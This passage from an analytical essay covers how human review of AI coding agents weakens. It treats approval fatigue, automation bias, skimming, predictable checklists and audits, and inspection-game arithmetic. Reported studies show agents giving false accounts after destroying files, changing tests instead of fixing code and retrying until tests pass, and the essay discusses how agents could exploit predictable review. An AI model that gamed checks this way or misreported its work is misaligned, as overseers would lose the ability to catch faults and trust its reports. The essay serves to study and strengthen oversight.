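About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same. Reviews also came later, at a median of 13.5 hours after the agent opened the pull request, up from 3.9 hours earlier on. That time includes waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is likely, and conclude that the overall pattern fits reflexive habituation better than well-founded trust.

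The difficulty is that the agents may have improved. Their makers updated all four of the main agents in the study during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. Suppose that 40% of an agent's changes are faulty and that a reviewer approves every sound change and catches 80% of the faulty ones. The reviewer then approves

60% + 40% × 20% = 68%.

If the agent improves so that only 30% of its changes are faulty, the same reviewer approves

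70% + 30% × 20% = 76%.

But if the agent stays the same and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 60%, approvals also reach

60% + 40% × 40% = 76%.

The approval rate is the same whether the agent improves or the reviewer gets careless. But the number of faulty changes that get through falls from 8 in every 100 to 6 if the agent improves, and doubles to 16 if the reviewer gets careless.

Yu and colleagues give several reasons to suspect that reviewers scrutinized agents' changes less, but none of them rules out the possibility that the agents improved. They point out that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell while approval of agents' changes rose. This suggests that reviewers didn't become more lenient about everything, but we would expect the same pattern if only the agents were improving. The agents' pull requests also didn't get smaller, but their code could have improved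 without getting shorter.

They also fitted a statistical model for each reviewer and found that approval tracked the number of reviews done more closely than the date. But the two rise together for any one reviewer, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so there was little data to separate their effects.

Their best evidence is that reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, with the largest fall among those whose approval rate rose. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. But comments could also fall because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, or because people write fewer comments on changes they approve. Habituation remains plausible, especially given the experiments on warnings. To establish it, researchers would need to measure how many faults reviewers missed, for example by planting known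 errors at the same rate early and late.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of 2,860 GitHub projects to measure how often projects merged pull requests without human review. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones.

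The fall in unreviewed changes and Yu and colleagues' findings can both be right, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as opposed. Yu and colleagues studied how people behaved once they were reviewing, in the first seven months of 2025, and the fall in unreviewed changes came mainly after that. People could be reviewing more of the agents' changes while looking less closely at each one.

The overall catch rate depends on both the share of changes people review and the share of faults they catch in those changes. Neither study measured a catch rate, so the numbers here are invented. If people review half of all changes and catch 60% of the faults in them, they catch 30% of all faults. If they later review 88% of changes but catch only 40% of the faults in them, the overall catch rate rises to 35%.

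A pull request recorded as human-reviewed may also have had very little independent review. In the average project studied by Agarwal and colleagues, the person who started the agent was the only person in the discussion of 40.1% of agents' pull requests. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only person involved in 21.5%. Agents' work receives more independent review than people's work if the person who starts an agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author. They can reject the code, but they are unlikely to be as demanding as a colleague with no stake in it.

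Other counts of unreviewed code also depend heavily on what researchers include. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had received no review of any kind. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of agents' pull requests had received no review, compared with 35% of people's, so agents' work was slightly more likely to be reviewed.

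Many of those reviews came only from other AI systems. In the shared projects, at least one person reviewed 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that scrutiny depended on the kind of change. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests received no human review, compared with 41% of their restructurings of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every kind. The researchers suggest that projects are saving their attention for riskier changes, which would be sensible. But the pattern also makes scrutiny predictable from the kind of change, which the agent knows and partly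 controls, so agents could exploit it.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

If people become less reliable as requests pile up, asking them to review everything could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automatic filter gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the others to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability is

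r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C)).

Here r(l) is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, l is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until l exceeds C. After that, r(l) falls by a fixed amount with each review until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets the drop per review at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action up to the 25th review, but has a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

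Turan tested this on 125 actions by coding agents, weighted towards hard cases. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, escalating everything let 39% through, compared with 22% under the best policy.

Escalating less can help because harmless requests use up the reviewer's capacity before a dangerous one arrives. Suppose a dangerous action is 60th in line when the filter escalates everything, and the reviewer catches it 30% of the time. If the filter removes 22 harmless actions ahead of it, it moves up to 38th, and the reviewer catches it 74% of the time. But the filter will also let some dangerous actions run without review, so the best policy balances the filter's misses against the reviewer's.

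In the model, oversight works best below full escalation because of the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. The curve also assumes that fresh reviewers never miss anything, whereas most of Anthropic's testers did. The percentages therefore don't predict how real reviewers would perform.

The formula also treats every review as equally tiring and leaves out recovery. In the clinical records, repeated, uninformative requests appeared to do more damage than a heavy workload, and in the warning experiments, attention partly returned after a day's rest. A more realistic model would need to distinguish between kinds of request and allow for breaks. As a next step, Turan proposes a study that fits the curve to real people.

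The order of review also matters. In Turan's formula, an extra request can worsen only the reviews that come after it. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones after them would do no damage, and escalating everything would be at least as safe as escalating less. A team checking a backlog of finished work can review in that order, but a person answering approval prompts usually can't, because the agent stops at each prompt and the later requests don't exist yet. An agent also influences how many requests it makes, so it could deliberately exploit this kind of decline in scrutiny, which Turan also simulates.

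## Skimming long outputs and trusting surface signs

Reviewers pay less attention as requests repeat. A single output can also be too long to read in the time available, so the reviewer skims it and relies on signs of quality, such as a clear summary or passing tests. Many of these signs are produced by the AI under review, so it matters how readily people accept a machine's description of its work.

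### Two errors in relying on a machine

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and others, describes one of the founding experiments. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another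 six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five, though people might rely on it less by then. The errors that remained with the aid were much more concentrated on the events where it failed.

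Experts make the same kind of error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

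Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions helped people. To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, we need to know how people perform without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below it.

Training in AI may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model's advice, which contained errors for one group but not for the other. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group offered error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group offered erroneous advice scored about 14 percentage points less. The newsletter attributes the gap to exposure to AI,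 but both groups were offered AI advice, so the errors are the more likely cause.

### Why people skip the harder checks

People also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes similar evidence from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

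Skimming can be a sensible use of time, because harder checks take longer and catch fewer faults. Suppose that 5% of changes are faulty and that each missed fault leads to ten hours of extra work. If checking a simple change takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of faults, it saves an average of 24 minutes of that work, so the check is worthwhile. If checking a tangled change takes 40 minutes and catches only 40% of faults, it saves an average of 12 minutes, so the reviewer does better to skip the check.

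But tangled changes may be faulty more often. If 20% of them are faulty, the same check saves 48 minutes and is worth making.

A difficult task doesn't always have this effect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that people made both omission and commission errors when they prescribed drugs with software that gave warnings, but they didn't make more of them when tasks were more complex or were interrupted. A suggestion may be easy to check even when the task is complex, so this result doesn't rule out that how hard a suggestion is to check affects errors.

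### What people read in a long code change

Coding agents give reviewers much more to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting them.

Some developers still read everything. One interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues approved "every single line" because coworkers relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others were selective. One looked at the overall shape of a change, then at its key parts. Another read the method signatures, which give each function's name and inputs, and asked whether each function was needed. A third had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the code. Such a diagram makes a large change easier to follow, but the developer has to rely on the agent's description of its own work.

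The order of files in a review tool also affects what people notice. GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files nearer the top received more comments, even after adjusting for factors such as the number of lines added.

They then ran an experiment to test whether a file's position affected whether reviewers found the defect in it. They asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review five files of similar length, with one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. About half the participants saw those two files in the opposite order. One defect was an unhandled special case, which 34 of 56 people found when it was in the first file (61%), compared with 18 of 50 when it was in the last (36%). For the other defect, the figures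 were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. More than 70% of participants thought position had made no difference to whether they found each defect.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests. They counted how often files were later part of a bug fix, as a sign that reviewers had missed something. The share of files later fixed rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This is a crude measure of missed faults, since a file can need fixing later for reasons unrelated to the original review.

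The size of the change had a clearer effect on comments. With each additional file, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. This is roughly what we would expect if reviewers left the same number of comments whatever the size of the change. Going from ten files to eleven would then lower the average number of comments per file by 9%.

Fewer comments per file did not reliably mean more faults. Later bug fixes involved over 60% of files in changes with two or three files, 35% in changes with ten, and over 59% in changes with more than twenty. The study suggests that very small changes may leave reviewers without enough context, but they may also simply be different kinds of change.

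An agent partly controls the size and layout of a change, so it could exploit this uneven attention, although none of these studies shows an agent doing so.

### Signs that stand in for checking

Reviewers who can't read everything look for quicker signs of quality, such as fluent writing and citations. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy, and another in which users treated the presence of citations the same way. Language models can write fluently even when they are wrong, and citations are more useful than fluency only if someone looks them up.

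A confident summary can mislead in the same way. One developer in the Microsoft interviews estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons for doing something 10% of the time, and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of file damage. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, gave a false account in 11%, and acknowledged the harm in 21%. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These rates apply only to failures that people reported, but a reviewer most needs an accurate summary after a failure.

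Passing tests are stronger evidence, because a test runs the code. But a test covers only what its author thought to check. If an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can enter both, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents to write checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. Some checks missed violations, and others were stricter than the specification.

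Agents may also satisfy the tests without doing the rest of the job. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to reproduce the behaviour of a software library, scored the results with 222 tests run on a demonstration application, and audited the library separately. It concludes, in its subtitle, that agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". A few of the 290 reports describe an agent changing what the tests required instead of fixing the faulty code. Reviewers may miss this, since Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes to tests were especially likely to go unreviewed.

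Five developers in the Microsoft interviews relied on an agent's plan as a record of what it had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers put more effort into planning so they could supervise less later. However, one developer in that study described agents as "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

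A plan can be especially unreliable in long sessions. A model can work only with the text in its current context, and the software around it condenses that text when a session gets too long. In 28 of the 290 reports, this removed the user's instructions from the context, and in 38 the agent ignored instructions. For either reason, an agent could depart from a plan agreed at the start while the reviewer, who still has the original copy, assumes that the agent followed it.

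One developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is useful evidence that an answer is correct, but it is much weaker if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### What the interface leaves out

Poor checks can also result from interfaces that don't show reviewers what they need to see. An approval prompt may show a routine command, such as the setup script mentioned earlier, but not what the command will do to the user's files. Even an alert reviewer who read every word of the prompt would have no reason to refuse.

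*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributed 218 of its 290 reports at least partly to the software that runs the agent's commands, 168 to the model, and 105 to weak review, with many reports counted in more than one category. Weak safeguards in the software contributed about twice as often as weak review.

Code-review tools have a milder version of the same problem, because they show comments and approvals without making clear how carefully anyone examined each file. A file with no comments may be sound, or the reviewer may never have reached it. In a survey of 1,355 developers described in *Does Order Matter?*, only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was the best way to present files.

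### The evidence reviewers ask for

Many reviewers know these signs are unreliable. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and asked each the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Reviewers' usual practice | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
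| Block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and record the remaining uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

65% of respondents said they ran or inspected tests to verify difficult logic in AI-written changes, compared with 52% for human-written ones, but they were less willing to treat passing tests as enough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed automated tests. The size of that difference is uncertain because the AI question specifically mentioned a human explanation and always came second.

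If reviewers do what they say, they are moving from relying on surface signs to checking changes directly. Of the kinds of evidence they can use, their own reasoning takes the most effort, and it gets harder as changes grow. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 27% mentioned the changes' scope or volume.

Practice may not have changed as much as the survey suggests. Singh and colleagues found that labelling code as written by AI or by a person had no clear effect on developers' decisions. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) is an eye-tracking study in which reviewers saw human-written code with an AI label. According to its title, the label added time but not scrutiny. People can also be wrong about their own reviewing, as most of Fregnan and colleagues' participants were about file position. The survey is good evidence of what reviewers think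 they ought to require, but weaker evidence of what they do.

### When skimming is good triage

One could defend skimming as efficient triage, since reviewers have to choose what to read and surface signs help them choose. One developer in the Microsoft interviews went further, arguing that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests covered everything the product should do. That seems right in principle, but someone would then have to check the tests as carefully as they would have checked the code.

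Triage works as long as the surface signs are much more common on good work than on bad. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, gets 80 right and makes a faulty change on the other 20. The tests pass all 80 sound changes and 30% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who rejects whatever fails the tests catches 14 of the 20 faults (70%) without reading any code, which for many purposes is a good result for very little effort.

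Now suppose that the agent can run the tests itself and try up to five times, handing over the first version that passes. On the 20 tasks it can't do properly, each faulty attempt still has a 30% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the five passes is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

About 17 of the 20 faulty changes now pass the tests, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 17%. The tests and the reviewer haven't changed, but a pass is now less informative because the agent keeps working until it gets one.

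This example is deliberately pessimistic. A failed test often helps an agent find and fix a real fault, which is why developers let agents run tests. Repeated attempts do the most damage when passing the tests is easier for the agent than doing the task. Across many tasks, training can also select for passing checks without doing the task if developers reward passing tests or a reviewer's approval.

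A reviewer may also mistake the loss for progress. In the example, the share of changes that pass the tests rises from 86% to 97%, although the agent is no better at the work.

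## Reused checklists and inspections that can be predicted

Reusing a checklist saves a reviewer the effort of working out what to look for. This is often worthwhile, because whoever wrote the list probably thought harder about it than a busy reviewer would. But a list that stays the same while the work changes will miss new kinds of fault, and anyone who knows the list can tell what it leaves out. Researchers have studied the first problem in surgery and both problems in financial auditing.

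### What a checklist does well, and how it decays

Checklists help skilled people remember simple steps that they sometimes leave out when they are busy, and reading a list aloud gives everyone in the room a chance to notice a missed step. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

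Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Some of the improvement probably came from steps that teams had been forgetting. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and the share for whom the team completed all six basic safety measures that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. But one hospital completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after it introduced the checklist, and its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped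 there, or staff may have taken more care because they knew that researchers were counting complications. Chance could also have played a part. Haynes and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully separate the checklist's effect from the effect of being studied.

A much larger study in Ontario was less encouraging. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared over 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a surgical checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance, and complications hardly changed.

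The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's death rate was already low, and the result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a slight rise. In the earlier study, the four hospitals in high-income countries also had no statistically significant fall in deaths, with the rate going from 0.9% to 0.6%. But the Ontario data make it unlikely that adopting a checklist halves deaths in a hospital system like Ontario's.

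The hospitals also introduced the list differently. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local project leader, learned where its practice was weak, and received training and a visit from the researchers. Ontario introduced checklists across the province and required hospitals to publish how often they used them. Its hospitals reported using them in nearly every operation, but a completed form can't show whether the team paid attention.

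Closer studies have often found that hospitals don't follow their own checklist policies. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore sent trained observers to ten hospitals, where they recorded 854 operations and found poor compliance (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* found full compliance in 38.6% of 267 operations and none in 35.6%. At a hospital in Ethiopia, staff used the checklist in 39.7% of 282 operations (Melekie and Getahun, 2015, *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*). These hospitals may be very different from Ontario's, so their figures don't explain the Ontario result, but they do show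 that a hospital's adoption of a checklist is weak evidence that its staff carry out the checks.

A checklist can decay in this way because ticking a box takes much less effort than doing the check. If a manager or regulator sees only the ticks, a team that skips the checks looks the same as a team that does them. Simon's point about tangible goals applies here because a complete form is easier to observe than a safe operation. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators who wrote down readings without noticing them.

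Neglecting a surgical checklist is dangerous, but skipping an item last week doesn't make an infection more likely in this week's patient. A fixed list has a further weakness when the people under inspection can learn what the inspector checks, because they can then exploit what it leaves out.

### Auditing the same way as last year

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and they usually return to the same company year after year. Repeating last year's work is a common habit, which *Planned audit hours* (2001) calls the "same as last year" approach. It saves effort, and it often makes sense because most companies don't change completely in a year.

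In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) asked 111 junior auditors to rate 19 risk factors for an imaginary client, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some auditors received a form already filled in with last year's ratings and evidence. The others received a blank form and could look up the same information in a separate file.

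Auditors with the prefilled form were worse at spotting the risks that had changed but better at rating the five that hadn't. A reviewer of an AI system who starts from last month's completed checklist could similarly miss risks that changed when the developer updated the model.

Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons why people keep a prefilled answer. It looks like an answer the firm would accept, leaving it alone may feel safer than changing it wrongly, and keeping it takes less effort. Auditors' answers to follow-up questions gave some support to the first and third reasons. The researchers told some auditors that the firm mainly wanted them to get the direction of any change right, and explained why this mattered. Auditors who had the prefilled form and this instruction did about as well on the changed risks as auditors who had a blank form and no instruction. The evidence that the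 instruction helped the prefilled group more than the blank-form group was borderline.

Auditors in practice are similarly reluctant to change. The Journal of Accountancy's *Gauging risk assessment and response processes* (2020) describes a survey of 83 experienced auditors at 21 firms. Almost all the risks they reported had also come up in the previous year's audit, and only 41% of the auditors had changed their overall approach in response to the risks they identified. Mark Beasley, one of the researchers, wondered whether auditors were being "lulled into their routine approach", but also said that keeping much the same strategy was "not wrong". A company whose main risk last year was overstated revenue probably has the same risk this year.

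When auditors repeat the same tests, the company can learn from the repetition too. *A classroom example of the deleterious effects of auditor predictability* (Spires and Ward, 2015) uses numerical examples and students' decisions to show how this makes auditors less effective against deliberate fraud. If auditors always examine transactions above $10,000, for instance, a dishonest manager has a reason to keep false ones below that amount.

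*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires auditors to "incorporate an element of unpredictability" in the choice, timing and extent of their procedures when they respond to the risk of fraud. The standard requires this because people inside the company who know the usual procedures may be better placed to conceal fraud. Its examples include visiting a site unannounced and testing amounts that would normally be too small to matter. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

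In 2010, the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, adopted *AS 2301*, a standard under which auditors should vary their procedures unpredictably "from year to year".

The international standard also distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind the misstatement was intentional, and warns that procedures that are good at detecting error may not detect fraud. An honest bookkeeper makes mistakes without regard to which transactions the auditor examines, so a fixed procedure can keep finding them. But the standard leaves the amount of unpredictability to the auditor's professional judgement. An auditor could comply by adding one small surprise to an otherwise familiar audit, which would do little to stop a manager who knows the rest.

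### Emissions tests and restaurant inspections

Volkswagen exploited a fixed inspection of its diesel cars. Regulators in the United States measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car followed a set pattern of speeds on rollers. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

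All three conditions for an exploitable regularity held. The chance of detecting excess emissions was high in the laboratory and close to zero on the road, the software could sense which situation the car was in, and it could change the emissions accordingly. The fraud began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions on ordinary roads, which the official test did not do.

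People at Volkswagen designed this behaviour by giving the software a rule to follow. The case shows that people can use software to exploit a predictable test, but not that software will discover such a rule unaided. An AI model would have to learn the rule in training or work it out while doing a task.

Food-safety inspections vary in predictable ways, though there is no sign that anyone exploits this. Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of inspections for *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* and found that inspectors recorded more violations after visiting an establishment that had done badly, and fewer as the day went on. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, the number fell by 3.2% with each further inspection that day, and by 5.1% when an inspection was likely to make the inspector finish late.

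If the 3.2% drop compounds, the fifth restaurant inspected in a day receives about 12% fewer citations than it would have if inspected first. That difference is small compared with the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers over a session, but it matters to the restaurants and their customers because two equally dirty kitchens can receive different results.

A restaurant would find this pattern hard to use. It can't choose its place in the inspector's schedule, and it normally doesn't know that place or how the previous kitchen did. Even a manager who had read the study would have to keep the kitchen clean in case the inspector came first thing in the morning. The study gives no evidence that any restaurant took advantage of the pattern.

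A regulator can reduce predictability without waiting for someone to exploit it. The PCAOB also inspects audit firms, and for years it chose which audits to inspect mainly by risk. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the regulator was adding random selections to make its inspections harder to prepare for, although there was no evidence that firms could predict its choices.

### How much random inspection is enough

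A simple inspection game shows why randomness can matter so much. Suppose that someone is deciding whether to break a rule. They gain b if nobody inspects, and lose f if somebody does. Obeying the rule earns them nothing either way. If the probability of inspection is q and inspections always detect violations, the average payoff from breaking the rule is

(1 − q) × b − q × f.

Breaking the rule stops paying when this is zero or less, which means that

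q ≥ b / (b + f).

If the violator gains 1 when missed and loses 9 when caught, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At that inspection rate, they gain 1 nine times out of ten and lose 9 the tenth time, so they break even on average. If an inspector checks slightly more than 10% of items at random, the violator can expect to lose from any violation, even one in an item that the inspector ends up not checking.

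Now suppose the inspector still checks 10% of items, but the violator knows which ones. The violator will obey the rule on those items and break it on the other 90%, gaining 1 each time at no risk. The inspector does the same work as with random inspection and again finds nothing, but there could now be 90 violations in every 100 items instead of none.

A heavy penalty can't make up for an inspection that never happens. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties over its emissions cheating. But the official test never measured emissions on the road, and people who believed they had almost no chance of being caught there would have had little reason to worry about the penalty.

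Real inspections also miss things. If an inspection catches a violation with probability c, the chance of being caught is q × c, so the rule becomes

q × c ≥ b / (b + f).

With the same gain and loss, a reviewer who catches 60% of violations has to check about 17% of items to deter them. One who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, has to check about 74%. One who catches only 5% can't deter violations even by checking everything, because the chance of being caught stays below the required 10%. So tired reviewers can undermine deterrence even if they inspect at random.

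The reviewer's own incentives can also undermine deterrence. In the earlier example of approval prompts, where each missed danger takes two hours to repair, checking saves more time than it takes only when more than about 3 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. If checking deters violations so well that the rate falls below that level, the reviewer starts to see each check as a waste of time. If the reviewer then stops checking, violations become worthwhile again.

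Neither side can settle on one fixed choice, so in the theoretical solution both choose partly at random. An organisation can do better by committing to an inspection rate and keeping to it even when inspections find nothing. The auditing rule works partly as such a commitment, because it requires some unpredictability even in audits of clients that have never caused trouble.

### What deterrence would mean for an AI model

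People who evaluate AI systems often inspect them in a fixed way. They score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, or run each new version of a model on the same test questions. They do this because two versions can be compared fairly only if they are tested on the same questions, and because a shared rubric keeps raters consistent. Audit firms like prefilled forms for similar reasons.

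Raters who follow a fixed rubric never check anything it omits. If they score an answer's accuracy and tone but never open its citations, a false citation won't lower the score. A static test set has the same weakness, and developers can exploit it without meaning to. If they repeatedly build several versions of a model and keep whichever scores best, they will gradually select for strengths that happen to raise the test score, even if the model doesn't recognise the test.

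Even when an inspection is known to be fixed, the inspection game applies only if being caught brings a penalty and the violator responds to that penalty. The international auditing standard similarly describes deterrence as persuading people not to commit fraud because they are likely to be detected and punished. Whether an AI model faces such a penalty depends on whether it is still in training.

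During training, reward can take the place of b and f in the inspection formula. The formula applies even if the model doesn't fear a penalty or know how often reviewers check, because over many examples training favours whichever behaviour earns more reward on average.

Suppose that a model can either attempt a task properly or take a shortcut that only looks like success. A proper attempt succeeds with probability s and earns 1 when it does. The shortcut earns 1 if nobody checks it and 0 if a reviewer catches it. An unchecked shortcut therefore earns 1 − s more than a proper attempt does on average, and a shortcut that is caught earns s less. Putting these in place of b and f gives

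q ≥ (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + s) = 1 − s.

On an easy task, where proper attempts succeed 90% of the time, checking 10% of answers at random is enough to stop training from favouring the shortcut. On a hard task, where proper attempts succeed only 20% of the time, reviewers have to check 80%. Reviewers therefore have to check the largest share of answers on the tasks where the model is weakest, which are often the hardest for people to check.

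They could raise the penalty instead. If a caught shortcut earns −7 rather than 0, the threshold on the hard task falls from 80% to 10%. But a heavy penalty would also push the model away from good work that reviewers sometimes reject by mistake. And if the catch rate varies with a feature the model can detect, training can teach it to take shortcuts only where reviewers rarely catch them. A larger penalty makes that distinction more valuable to learn.

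After release, this kind of cost may disappear. A deployed model usually doesn't learn from an individual verdict, because its parameters stay the same while people use it. When a user refuses a dangerous command, the refusal prevents that harm, but it may do nothing to make the next dangerous command less likely. In the formula, f = 0 gives

q ≥ b / (b + 0) = 1,

so nothing short of checking every item, and catching every violation, would remove the incentive.

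Later training, or the refusal itself, might deter an agent from attempting actions that users refuse. Developers could add refused actions to the data for a later round of training, which would discourage the behaviour in the next version of the model. Within a session, an agent can see that the user refused a command and may change its approach, especially if training has taught it to respect refusals. But it could either avoid the refused command or find another way to do the same thing, and the refusal alone doesn't determine which.

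A model might also avoid violations because it expects its developer to retrain or withdraw it if it is caught. That would be deterrence in the ordinary sense, but it requires a model that knows about these consequences and cares enough to weigh them while doing an unrelated task. Developers would have reason to worry about such a model, since it would behave well only as long as it expected to be caught. Penalties also can't deter the honest mistakes that Anthropic listed among the causes of dangerous actions, because the agent doesn't know it is making them.

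The company behind a model, by contrast, can respond to penalties much as Volkswagen could. If a regulator tests models unpredictably and fines companies for the faults it finds, companies have a reason to look for faults before release. The threat of fines deters careless or dishonest companies, but it affects a model only through the changes its company makes to it.

If random inspection in deployment doesn't deter faults, it protects people only from the ones reviewers find. Reviewers who check a random 10% of a model's actions and catch 90% of the faults in them stop only 9% of all faults. They can still use the sample to estimate how common faults are across all the model's actions. With a fixed sample, they could find no faults while faults accumulate in the actions they never check.

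## How training on approval can teach a model its reviewers' habits

When developers train a model on reviewers' verdicts, a gap in review can affect which faults the model produces as well as which ones people catch.

### Why approval cannot separate better work from better-looking work

An output can win approval by being correct, or by being wrong in a way that the reviewer misses. The approval rate adds the two together:

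approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f.

Here c is the share of outputs that are correct, a is the share of correct outputs that reviewers approve, and f is the share of wrong outputs that they approve. The catch rate is 1 − f, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − a.

Suppose that half the outputs are correct, and that reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is

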